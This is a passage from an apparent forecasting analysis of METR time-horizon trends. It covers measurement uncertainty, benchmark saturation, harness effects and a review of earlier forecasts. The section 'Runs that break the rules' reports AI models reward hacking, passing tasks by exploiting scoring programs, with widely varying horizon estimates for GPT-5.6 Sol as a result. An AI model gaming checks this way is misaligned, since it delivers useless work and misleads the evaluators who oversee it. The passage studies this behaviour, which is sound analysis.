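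METR gets these intervals from a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon for each draw. Opus 4.6 solves so many of the long tasks that its horizon depends on the few it fails, and no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's Becker told Lee that a single task more or less could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reports an upper bound of 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the enlarged one.

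An error in the newest point tilts the whole line. With Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its interval, the fit to data from 2024 onward gives 179 hours for mid-2027, and with Opus 4.6 at the top it gives 687 hours. The fit to data from 2023 onward changes less, from 75 to 191 hours, because its points cover a longer period.

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview doesn't show which line is better, because both lines fall inside its interval. On 7 April 2026, the date of the model's system card, the line from 2023 was at about 9 hours and the line from 2024 was at about 14.

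One of the original time-horizon study's main authors wrote in a METR post (2026) on its limitations that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is 6.9 points wide, or about half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

### METR's study of its own assumptions

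The bootstrap accounts for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for the analyst's decisions. METR examined those decisions in March 2026 by changing them one at a time. The effects were largest for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Change | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Other curves for success against task length | up to 35% lower |
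| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | roughly 10–15% lower |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

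METR tried eleven alternatives. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, such as by capping the success rate at 99.5%. Others assumed no particular formula. The estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on unseen task families.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could train on them. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while other models' horizons generally changed by 5 to 10%. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five research tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 nearly always solved four of these, which Opus 4.5 had solved between 0% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and show how much a few tasks can change a result.

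METR is least sure about how long the tasks take people. It estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest listed times are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data are often partly error, and this raises the estimated time horizons of the strongest models.

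To correct for noise in the task lengths, METR used a method called SIMEX. It added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60% for frontier models.

Nearly all these changes lower recent 50% horizons, and most stay within the original intervals. Revising only Opus 4.6's horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes, lowers the 2024 fit's forecast from 276 to 210 hours. A forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 itself falls by the full 40%, from 180 to 108 hours.

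### Errors that models share

METR tests every model on mostly the same tasks, so the errors in the models' horizons are not independent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and on none that take two to four, so its horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. Several other 2025 models had horizons in the same range, and their estimates depended on the same 14 tasks.

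METR's intervals for the twelve record-setters since GPT-4o imply a typical error of about 0.5 doublings per model. If those errors were independent, the models should scatter around the trend line by at least that much. They scatter by only 0.34 doublings, which also suggests that many of the estimates are off in the same direction, although twelve models are too few to prove it.

Repeated runs of one model on one task are correlated, so they add less information than the same number of independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all runs were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have only successes or only failures. The actual share is 83%. If the correlation between runs is ρ, then n runs contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six runs contain less information than two independent runs.

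METR's enlarged suite can't independently confirm the results of the original one because the two overlap. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), their public data sets have 155 tasks and 1,707 runs in common.

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. The regression above gives almost the same interval, 110 to 162 days, but it measures the scatter of the models around the line, while METR's interval measures how much the slope could change with a new set of tasks. A complete range would include both sources of uncertainty, as well as the uncertainty in human times. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* warns that its intervals are too narrow because it treats those times as known.

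Shared errors matter less if METR measures the future model on the same tasks, because the new score would contain much the same error as the old ones. If the tasks change, the new score would no longer share that error. METR estimates that the choice of tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

### Record-setters and release dates

Luck can inflate a record. If two models are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of 0.5 doublings, the higher result will be too high by 0.28 doublings on average, or 21%. The bias grows with the number of models and the size of the error, so it is probably larger now than in 2024.

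A fit to all 17 models that Donahue lists since 2024, including those that set no record, gives a doubling time of 108 days and a forecast of 217 hours, compared with 276 for the record-setters alone. Some of the added models really are weaker, which explains part of the difference. The record-setter fit is better for forecasting the highest value METR will publish, because luck will affect the next record too. As a forecast of what the best model can actually do, 276 hours is probably too high.

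METR also chooses which models to test. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the trend line is too low.

Whether a model launches just before or just after the forecast date can change the result as much as months of progress. On 4 February 2026, the longest horizon of any released model in Donahue's table was 5.9 hours. The next day, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which raised the record to 12 hours. At a doubling time of 105 days, the trend line takes more than three months to rise that much.

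Since GPT-4o, the gaps between record-setting models have ranged from 6 to 113 days. The average age of the record on a random date is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their sum, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap. That gives 38 days, or about a third of the doubling time, so the best model on 30 June 2027 should be about 20% below the trend line on average.

Publishing a result adds a further delay after a model's release. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and according to the log on its page, it added Opus 4.6 after 15 days, GPT-5.2 after 55 and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. A model released in May 2027 might therefore not have a published time horizon by the end of June.

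### One combined range

The following estimate is for the best model released by 30 June 2027, whenever METR publishes the result. It gives equal weight to the fits from 2023 and 2024 because the residuals support the steeper slope, but that slope may not last. The midpoint between 102 and 276 hours on a logarithmic scale is 168 hours. Subtracting 20% for the age of the record leaves 134 hours.

If the sources of error are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The table gives each standard deviation in doublings.

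| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year of the fit | 0.72 | 31% |
| Choice of tasks | 0.65 | 26% |
| Scatter of a single model around the line | 0.55 | 18% |
| Height and slope of each fitted line | 0.52 | 16% |
| METR's modeling choices | 0.30 | 5% |
| Age of the record on the target date | 0.24 | 3% |

The value for the starting year is half the distance between the two forecasts. The value for the choice of tasks combines METR's factor of two with its range of 107 to 161 days for the slope, applied over the 510 days after Opus 4.6. The scatter and line errors come from averaging the variances of the two regressions. The last value comes from the gaps between records. The value for modeling choices is a judgment, set at about half of the 35% reduction METR found with other curves.

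The variances add up to 1.66, so the total standard deviation is 1.29 doublings. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations in each direction, which is 1.65 doublings, or a factor of 3.1. The combined range is about 43 to 420 hours, or roughly one to ten working weeks.

The range may be slightly too wide because some of the sources of uncertainty overlap. For example, the 2024 bend in the trend both separates the two forecasts and increases the scatter around the longer line. But the range doesn't allow for any change in the trend after February 2026. The superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, would give a forecast 1.7 times the straight-line one.

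A forecaster who knew which starting year to use could remove the largest source of error in the table, but the range would still extend by a factor of 2.6 in each direction. The choice of tasks would then account for more than a third of the remaining variance.

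## What if the benchmark runs out or changes before the date?

The forecast of 43 to 420 hours for mid-2027 can be checked only if METR is able to measure horizons that long, on tasks comparable to those behind the trend.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats every benchmark score as the joint product of a model and a measuring setup. In slightly simplified form, his formula is

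Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, h is the benchmark version, p is the harness and instructions, r is the computing budget, j is the scoring procedure and ε is noise. Forecasters want to predict θ but observe only the score, Y. If h, p, r or j changes before 30 June 2027, Y can jump even if the models haven't improved, or stay the same when they have.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

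Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or more. METR runs each task six times, so a test of a 200-hour forecast would depend mostly on 30 runs. Suppose each of the five tasks takes a person 20 hours and the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length (β = 1).

| True 50% horizon | Chance of success on a 20-hour task | Expected successes in 30 runs |
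|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 71% | 21.4 |
| 100 hours | 83% | 25.0 |
| 200 hours | 91% | 27.3 |
| 400 hours | 95% | 28.6 |

Doubling a model's horizon from 100 to 200 hours adds only about two successes in 30 runs, while a single faulty task that no model can pass removes six. With that faulty task included, a model that solved the other four tasks every time would appear to have a horizon of 80 hours. If a model passed all 30 runs, its estimate would have no upper limit. METR's real fit also uses shorter tasks, but a model this strong passes nearly all of them, so they barely help distinguish 100 hours from 200.

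METR released this suite on 29 January 2026. It took 99 days until METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the ceiling matters only because METR measures horizons at 50% success. He sees plenty of headroom in the existing tasks at 80%, and even more at 95%. He is right, but the headroom at 80% won't last long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. If that kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 15-fold by the target date, to 16 hours or slightly more, which is where METR's long tasks run out. But METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

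A benchmark that a model has nearly maxed out can still settle a forecast if the predicted score is well below the benchmark's ceiling. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on the tasks from *Think Fast*, which models answer without written reasoning. Astra solved so many of them that the estimate of its 50% horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of Astra's range is above 7 minutes, so it passed the first threshold more than a year early. The second threshold is within the range, so these tasks can't show whether Astra has reached it.

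Tests scored in percent also run out. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that Astra had since reached 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

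In about 14 months, the odds of a right answer rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, doubling every 44 days on average. Continuing that trend to mid-2027 gives a score of 99.97%. The current set has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points, so the forecast amounts to a perfect score. It would probably come true, but it would do so whether the best model was slightly better than Astra or ten times better.

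A time horizon has no such maximum, but METR can measure it only while someone keeps building longer tasks.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. If a share e of the official answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without matching some of the key's wrong answers. OpenAI's models scored 86.4% in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. By April 2026, AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores.

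Such a cap can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Published MMLU scores rose from 86.4% in 2023 to 90.2% in 2025, so the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 1.4. Dividing both scores by the attainable maximum of 93.5% gives 92.4% and 96.5%, and the odds then rise by a factor of 2.2. Without this correction, a fitted logit line will be too flat near the top, and its forecast can still exceed the attainable maximum.

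FrontierMath had errors as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of those errors may not have affected any model's score. But if a fifth of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 80%, and a forecast of 95% could not have come true. Anyone who had forecast "the Tier 4 score" in 2025 would have had to decide a year later which version that meant.

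The errors in SWE-bench Verified had worse consequences. The benchmark measures how well models fix real problems in open-source software, using automated tests to check each fix. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model could score at most 83.6% on the benchmark without cheating.

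OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject other correct fixes. Faulty tests lower the scores and memorization raises them, so a trend line through the scores mixes both errors with real progress. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability and wanted to retire it. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. By mid-2027, there may be no new SWE-bench Verified scores to check a trend forecast against, or only scores that few people trust.

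The faults were concentrated in the problems that models had not yet solved. When the best model solves 20% of a test, its score comes mostly from sound questions, but by 80%, further gains depend on the remaining questions, most of which OpenAI found to be broken. The last points on a benchmark's trend line are therefore the least trustworthy, and a forecaster who starts from the latest record relies on them most.

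### Runs that break the rules

Even when the tasks are sound, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting its scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide on any score changes.

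If a model rarely cheats, this makes little difference. But suppose it makes 30 attempts at 20-hour tasks, with 12 honest successes, 3 honest failures and 15 successes that involved cheating. With β = 1 again, the horizon depends on how those 15 runs are counted.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Successes | Odds | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 of 30 | 0.67 | 13 hours |
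| Leave them out | 12 of 15 | 4 | 80 hours |
| Count them as successes | 27 of 30 | 9 | 180 hours |

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs that broke the rules. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the two higher ones are far above 16 hours, the longest horizon its tasks can reliably measure.

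Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, if its time horizon were 11.3 hours, but already past most of the straight-line forecasts for mid-2027 if it were 270 hours. The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 600 days of progress at 131 days per doubling, which is more than any choice of fitting period or curve moves a mid-2027 forecast.

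A run that fooled the scoring program is useless to someone who wants the work done, which is a reason to count it as a failure. But the model might have solved the same task honestly if it couldn't cheat, and then counting the run as a failure understates its ability. Leaving such runs out avoids bias in either direction only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will be easier than the full set, and the estimated horizon will be too long.

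### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

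OpenAI said that Astra saturates the benchmark, but Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the figure ARC Prize compares with other models. Its score on a different harness was 99.9%, and the choice between the two greatly affects the trend. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on 24 July. Using 62.7% for Astra, the odds doubled about every 21 days between the two models. Using 99.9%, they would have doubled every 3.7 days, but most of that rise would come from the change of harness.

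The higher score is useful for estimating what a customer could get out of Astra with good software, but extending a trend from earlier models requires a score from the harness those models used, even if Astra scores lower with that harness.

METR doesn't keep its harness fixed either. It tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, then chooses a suitable harness, which may be a general one or a company's own coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text that models read and write. These steps keep a poor setup from hiding what a model can do, but they also mean the time-horizon trend includes improvements in the software around the models. Marcus suspects that such tools account for much of the recent progress. Even if he is right, a forecast of METR's next figures should include their contribution, because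 METR will presumably keep choosing a good harness for each model.

### Joining the old suite to the new one

When a benchmark changes, forecasters have to join two series of scores. They can do this with the models that took both versions, by fitting a line on a logarithmic scale:

log2(H_new) = a + b × log2(H_old)

If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same and you can join the two series by shifting one up or down. If b is larger than 1, a doubling on the old suite becomes more than a doubling on the new one.

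Costa fitted this line to seven models that METR had measured on both its original and its enlarged suite. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. To convert a doubling time from the original suite to the enlarged one, a forecaster divides it by the slope.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Divided by 1.206 | METR's result on the enlarged suite |
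|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 on | 165 days | 137 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 90 days | 89 days |

The single slope reproduces both of METR's changes well, though Costa used METR's own horizons, so the match is not independent confirmation. Ignoring the slope can distort a forecast. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on the enlarged suite but keeps the original suite's doubling time of 165 days gets 100 hours for mid-2027. Converting the doubling time to 137 days gives about 160 hours.

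The slope also affects the long trend since 2019. METR never tested the models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so it joined their old horizons to the new horizons of later models. If horizons on the original suite had doubled steadily every 212 days, the combined chart would show a doubling time of 212 days before 2023 and 176 days afterwards, solely because the tasks changed. The acceleration in the actual chart can't all come from the change of tasks, since the original suite by itself shows a doubling every 165 days from 2023 on.

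Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Across the slope's confidence interval, the original suite's doubling time of 109 days becomes anywhere from 78 to 107 days, which gives forecasts between about 330 and 1,090 hours. Costa calculates that a slope error must be about 25% for seven models to have an 80% chance of revealing it. An error that size would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 105 and raise the mid-2027 forecast from 180 to about 350 hours. Detecting a 10% error would take around 31 common models, if they were spread out like the present seven. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper still.

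Whether two versions differ by a simple shift can also depend on the scale. Costa compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale, close to the 1 that a pure shift would give, but 1.31 on an ordinary scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic one. MMLU-Pro changes the questions and the number of answer options, so forecasters shouldn't expect a clean conversion. But joining the two on a logarithmic scale would nearly double the gaps between models for reasons largely unrelated to the models themselves.

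Epoch AI's index avoids pairwise links of this kind because it fits all models and benchmarks together, so new tests can replace saturated ones without ending the series. But each new fit can change old scores. If results from later models show that a new benchmark was easier than first estimated, the scores of models that did well on it may fall. Such a revision could make a forecast of 178.5 for mid-2027 miss by a point or two. Ho and colleagues also took many of their scores from outside sources, which generally used different harnesses for different models.

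### How much depends on METR

A second measuring program could show whether a jump came from the models or from METR's tasks, but Costa's audit suggests that the public record contains little independent measurement. He collected data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, along with 71 quantitative results such as benchmark scores and field experiments. METR's enlarged suite supplied 52 of the 71 results (73%), and these share tasks and methods, so they can't be used to check one another. The sum of the sources' squared shares, a measure of concentration, is 0.542, equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources.

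The claim that growing compute explains the trend is equally hard to test. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon. Companies had published too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

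Costa wrote this preprint alone and chose the systems himself, partly for an analysis that he then found impossible. The percentages describe only his sample. The gap for open-weight systems, for instance, is smaller than it looks, because METR's log lists horizons for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and several others that aren't in Costa's set of results from the enlarged suite. The dependence on METR is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone else times people on long tasks at this scale.

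### METR's suite in late 2026

In January 2026 METR wrote that it was working on more long tasks to avoid saturation. The new tasks arrived on 20 November, 295 days after the previous suite. At 131 days per doubling, the frontier's horizon grows almost fivefold in that time. A suite that takes as long to replace will therefore saturate before then unless it includes tasks several times longer than the best model can handle when the suite is released.

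The title of the November report by Kinniment and colleagues ends with "and are getting harder to measure". METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some without an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that in one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the results. Scores on such tasks depend partly on who judges them, so changing the raters could shift a trend, as changing the harness could. The report also has an appendix of diagnostics for time horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside such diagnostics, especially when a suite adds longer tasks.

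Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks of about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours for Astra, the same pace gives about 270 hours on 30 June 2027. The starting point and the slope come from the same suite, so this forecast needs no conversion. The line through models since 2024 on the older tasks gives a similar result, 276 hours. However, the reported task length and doubling time are both rounded and second-hand, and "about a work week" could easily be 30 hours or 50.

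To confirm a horizon of 270 hours, METR would need tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some that take a person several months. Timing people on such tasks is expensive and slow. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Ten 300-hour tasks, with one person each, would take 3,000 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's original study. The wages would come to only about $150,000, but each person would have to work full-time for seven and a half weeks, and some would fail. For most of its longest tasks, METR will probably have to rely on expert estimates of how long they take, as it did in January.

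METR will probably still publish a horizon for at least one leading model of mid-2027. It now has longer tasks, and its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. Under that policy, some models may go without a published horizon. In August 2026, METR still had none for the three models it had listed as unmeasured in May. If the leading models' horizons reach several hundred hours, METR may publish only a lower bound or again attach a warning to its estimate.

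Such a figure would come from the November tasks or their successors. To compare it with the 180 hours projected from the January suite, someone would first have to estimate the slope between the two suites, using models METR has measured on both.

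## How have earlier trend forecasts turned out?

Forecasters have been predicting benchmark scores for specific dates since at least 2021, so we can now check some of their forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized a contest in 2021 and 2022 to predict the best scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Models improved much faster than the forecasters expected, especially on MATH. In July 2022 Steinhardt and five colleagues published their own forecasts for 2023.

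In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he found that compute predicts the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average. Models also improved suddenly on some BIG-Bench tasks, which a smooth curve through earlier scores would have missed.

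### A two-step forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Two fit the score directly as a sigmoid function of either training compute or release date. The other four use an intermediate measure of general ability. They fit a straight line from compute or release date to that measure, using only frontier models, and then a sigmoid from the measure to the score, using all models.

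One such measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, the single number that best captures how models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. Suppose the best model's Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and the odds of solving a task double with every 50 points. If the best model solves half the tasks today, its odds will rise from 1 to 4 in a year, which corresponds to a score of 80%.

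For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to forecast the second, then to the two oldest to forecast the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models on six benchmarks, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Measure in between | From training compute | From release date |
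|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date combined with PC-1 did best, and release date combined with Elo came second. The researchers used the Elo version for their actual forecasts because almost every leading model has an Elo rating and companies no longer publish training compute for most of these models.

They forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

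Compared with the best published scores at the end of 2025, the three forecasts for strong harnesses had a typical error of 17 points, almost twice the 9.5 points in the backtest. The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the forecast of 66% on Cybench was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was too low by 0.40, which is 24% of the scale because the researchers had put the maximum at 1.67.

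Part of the explanation is that the forecasts were made eleven months ahead, while some of the backtest's windows were only two months long. The data also came mostly from models that predate reasoning models, and the researchers had warned that this might make their forecasts too low. The RE-Bench forecast was further handicapped because it relied on runs in which METR had spent little effort on the harness.

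They also forecast when models would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the level of human experts. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 1.13. That date is inside the interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

### The 2025 survey, benchmark by benchmark

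AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey from December 2024 that asked participants to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress. Epoch AI analyzed the results and found that the median forecast was close to the outcome on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. This accuracy was partly luck. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself. In tests by Epoch AI, which supplied the final score, o3 scored at most 18.7%, so participants who started from 24%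 were extrapolating from a result produced with a different test setup.

On RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 almost matched the result of 1.13. However, Gemini 3 Pro was tested on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some participants forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, apparently without checking for a ceiling.

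Participants were most wrong about Cybench. Their median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI concludes from the reasons they gave that many judged the tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Others expected companies not to report high scores because such scores might look dangerous. The result comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic managed to set up, so each task was worth 2.6 percentage points.

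For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. A major update in July 2025 had altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth of all its tasks depend on live websites.

On SWE-bench Verified, the participants expected 88%, and the best model reached 80.9%. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were the reason, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But if the faulty tests that OpenAI later found rejected every correct solution, a model could honestly score at most 83.6%, which is below both the 87% and 88% forecasts.

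Participants could also add an 80% interval to each forecast. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. Coverage was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench. It was much lower, at 58%, for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, but the companies reached about $30.4 billion.

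Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected this to happen later.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, finished third. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated results on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3's results.

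### Time horizons in 2026

In September 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser forecast that models would be able to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. This was close to METR's long-run trend at the time, in which GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would double every 212 days and reach about 6.6 hours by 30 June 2026.

If "able to work for eight hours" means a 50% horizon of eight hours, the forecast came true almost five months early. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though the margin is uncertain because METR's interval is wide. The forecast did less well at 80% success, where Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on METR's chart in May, had a horizon of just over three hours.

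On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend and raised the result slightly because horizons might recently have been growing faster.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's suite has 19 software tasks that take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it very plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

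Her original forecast depended heavily on the choice of slope. The table extends Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest at the time, from the model's release in late November 2025 to 31 December 2026.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 20 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 40 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 110 hours |

METR published these three slopes two weeks after Cotra's forecast. Her 80th percentile matches the middle slope, and her revised guess is close to the steepest. The horizon appears to have passed 24 hours. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means a horizon of 40 hours in September, doubling every 3.6 months would give about 85 hours by the end of December. Her January median would then be too low by a factor of 3.5, and her February guess slightly too high.

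Other forecasters also stayed close to the slow trend. At the beginning of February, a few days before Opus 4.6 came out, the median on Manifold's play-money market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* was about 20 hours, and traders gave a 5% probability to more than 50 hours.

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index did much better. The index stood at 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She expected 169 at the end of 2026, almost exactly what that slope gives. Astra reached 167 in September, and Epoch AI's fitted line reaches just under 170 on December 31. She made both forecasts on the same day, but she used the recent slope for the index and mostly the long-run slope for the horizon.

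The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on the 80% horizon, conducted from 20 April to 11 May. The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the general public.

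On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 196.5 days would have given 3.7 hours by the end of the year, and a doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. The panel's medians therefore match the slowest of METR's trends or fall slightly below it.

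### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains many predictions with dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed one year ahead would take about 18 months to arrive.

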